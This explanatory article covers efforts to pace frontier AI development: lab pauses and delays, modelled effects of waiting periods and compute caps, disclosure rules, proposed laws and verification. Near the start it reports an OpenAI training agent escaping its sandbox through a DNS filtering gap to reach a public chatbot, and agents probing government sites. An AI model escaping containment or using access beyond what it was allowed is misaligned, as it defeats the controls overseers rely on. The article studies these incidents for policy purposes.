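The restriction may have contained a dangerous model, but it hardly reduced the computing power going into research. Progress may have slowed by more than 2%, since experiments on weaker models can be less useful, and the figures cover only one week of one kind of training. Still, The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that this happened at a company that wanted its restriction to work. A company looking for ways around a rule could probably move even more of its research.

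OpenAI also introduced stricter monitoring. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

Developers can learn of a problem within minutes and still be slow to stop it. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got out of its sealed environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, and reached a public chatbot. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours after the alert, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found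 the Internet* (2026).

OpenAI abandoned that run and, five days after the escape, paused training of its latest models again. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The company expects to need more pauses as AI develops. Its two pauses show that a leading developer will interrupt valuable work after an accident, but the second was needed partly because the security improvements made after the first were not enough.

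### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic slowed down without a new incident forcing it to. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the delay helped the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

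The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on the capabilities of later models, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times describes the gap as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep up with one another. Amodei calls even six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

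It is hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That may well be true, but an outside check would be more reliable.

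### How much time would a delay buy?

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small because the modeled delay postpones a training run without stopping research. Anthropic's staff and agents can keep looking for better methods, and the postponed run can use whatever they find.

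A waiting period has a larger effect if a company maintains it long enough. Lifland estimated its effect on two milestones. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate how much it would delay superintelligence.

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
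|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Suppose each new model requires as much research as a company can now do in 12 months, and each makes research twice as fast as the one before. The next three models arrive after 12, 18 and 21 months. If each model can't be used for research until two months after it arrives, they arrive after 12, 19 and 23 months. Each two-month wait adds only one month, because the older model still does half as much work as the new one would. If each model made research only 10% faster, a two-month wait would add less than six days.

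A waiting period limits how fast the feedback loop can run. With a 60-day wait, one model can help build the next at most six times a year, however fast research becomes. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which limits the speed of a nuclear reaction.

The estimates depend on generous assumptions about the rule. For the longer wait, Lifland assumed the rule would begin in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement in a model. The estimates also depend on how fast AI would progress without the rule. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, notes that in the AI Futures Project's model, computing power grows by about 180% a year regardless of how AI progresses, and AI's research judgement improves very quickly. In ronbodkin's version, AI gets better at most tasks at that rate, but learns to recognise which measured gains have real value only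 a sixth as fast. That one change delays AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything by 20 months, from June 2027 to February 2029, which is far longer than the delay from any of the waiting periods.

A limit on research computing would slow progress more. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose capping the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities research. The cap would cover all its models, so the company couldn't move its chips from a restricted model to an unrestricted one, as OpenAI did in August. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Their example company currently uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research.

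elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine the two measures, because a cap works immediately while a waiting period changes how the feedback loop runs in the long term. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, whereas Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. By either standard, the measures that companies have adopted so far buy very little time.

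### When do companies' own rules require them to stop?

The August restrictions on Astra followed from the hacking threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, not from a threshold for AI research. The April 2025 version of the framework has separate thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. "Critical" means fully automated AI research. One sign would be that, for several months in a row, a new generation of models takes a fifth as long to develop as in 2024. If a model reached "Critical", OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

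Google DeepMind's 2025 framework distinguishes AI that substantially accelerates AI progress from AI that can do the work of any Google team researching AI capabilities at a comparable cost. Anthropic's policy in early 2025 had one threshold for AI that could automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher and a higher one for AI that could dramatically accelerate progress.

The newest models seem to be below the highest of these thresholds. Amodei wrote in November that AI could not yet build its successor without human intervention and understanding, though it might be able to soon. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its research. OpenAI's automated "intern" seems much closer to "High" than to "Critical". METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, which is well short of fivefold.

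A threshold based on the pace of progress may trigger too late. If a company stopped only after three months of progress at five times the usual pace, it would already have made 15 months' worth of advances.

### What would companies have to disclose?

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measurements that could give earlier warning. Some would come from experiments, such as testing whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. Others would come from company records, including the number of researchers, how they spend their time, and a list of actions that AI systems may take without human approval. One of the most useful would be the share of AI-generated research outputs found to have defects, broken down by how closely people had checked them.

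No single measurement is reliable, so the proposal combines several. For example, a company might have fewer researchers just because it cut costs. But if AI was also making more high-stakes decisions and its work contained more errors, there would be good reason to worry. Some measurements are expensive or sensitive. Tracking how researchers spend their time raises privacy problems, and a company may not want competitors to know how it divides its chips.

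Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. They suggest starting with reports on AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, the distribution of computing power, and computing's share of research spending.

OpenAI argues that the law should require companies, including itself, to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. The figures on Astra are a good example of what such a law could make public, though OpenAI chose which workloads to include. A legal requirement would be more useful if it also specified what companies had to count.

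### What would the proposed laws require?

Amodei's outline of an American law is among the most detailed from the head of an AI company. As quoted by Lifland, it would make these changes:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models.
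- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
- A significantly more capable model could not help to improve later models for the first 60 to 90 days. A government agency could extend this wait substantially.
- The government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stronger laws in most areas and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed the rules. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and objects to the company racing ahead to set an example.

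The AI Futures Project supports the testing and evaluators but doubts that decisions about individual models should control the pace of development. Nobody can yet reliably measure how dangerous a model is, so the government and the company would often disagree. Regulators could limit computing power without resolving those disagreements. The group's more ambitious plan, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing companies to be more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries.

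*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Anthropic endorsed their letter. The AI Futures Project argues that the US government would need almost no further preparation to require companies to slow down.

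The main obstacle in Washington is political. Condon reports that President Trump and China's president agreed in September to share information on AI dangers, but that Trump said afterwards the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### Could anyone verify a slowdown?

A rule that nobody can check would mainly slow down the companies that follow it. One way to check a waiting period before internal deployment is to have companies register their models. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company send an auditor a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the model's exact weights, then use that version only for safety testing until the wait is over. If the company trained the model further, the new version would have a different fingerprint and need its own wait.

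The fingerprint would prove which version the company had registered and when, but the auditor would also need records of what was running on the company's chips to check that nobody had used the model early.

Dean and Larsen explain how such records could work for a cap on research computing. A company would log every job with its user, chips, model and data. AI systems and people would sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

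The hardest part is sorting jobs into safety research and capabilities research. A technique that makes a model follow instructions better may make it both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also helps safety. This closes a loophole, but it could discourage some valuable safety work. Companies might also rent chips that don't appear in their records.

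Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method could not reliably verify a slowdown if companies tried hard to evade it. They think further measures could let auditors limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research could be using 21%. That would be a serious violation, but 21% is far below the 64% in their example. An agreement with China would be harder to verify, since the same checks would have to work in data centres run by a rival government.

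### Who would gain from a slowdown?

Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If China kept going at full speed, a year's delay in the United States alone could erase that lead.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) replies that a few months' lead in research matters less than America's roughly ninefold advantage in AI computing power. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese competitor, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at the same level of AI capability. An American company could then give up some speed and still keep up. China could reduce this advantage by pooling its chips in one project or getting around export controls.

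A slowdown in the United States might also slow China. Chinese companies can train their models on the outputs of American ones or steal American methods, and Lifland and colleagues argue that weaker American models would leave them less to copy. Lifland would go further than Amodei and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, Lifland would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

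Rules could also protect the companies already ahead, because a large developer can afford resident evaluators and extensive monitoring much more easily than a startup can. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation for its own benefit. Lawmakers could reduce this advantage by applying the rules only to the most advanced developers. Their competitors would then have a chance to catch up, but they might eventually build equally dangerous models, so the rules would have to cover them before then.

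If AI can do what its developers hope, delaying it would also mean more people die. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. A cap on research would still leave existing models in use. In Dean and Larsen's example, the share of computing power serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, so people would get more use out of today's AI while waiting longer for better systems.

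The downside of a slowdown also depends on what would have happened without one. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If a steadier pace prevented such accidents, it might delay the benefits of AI less than it seems.
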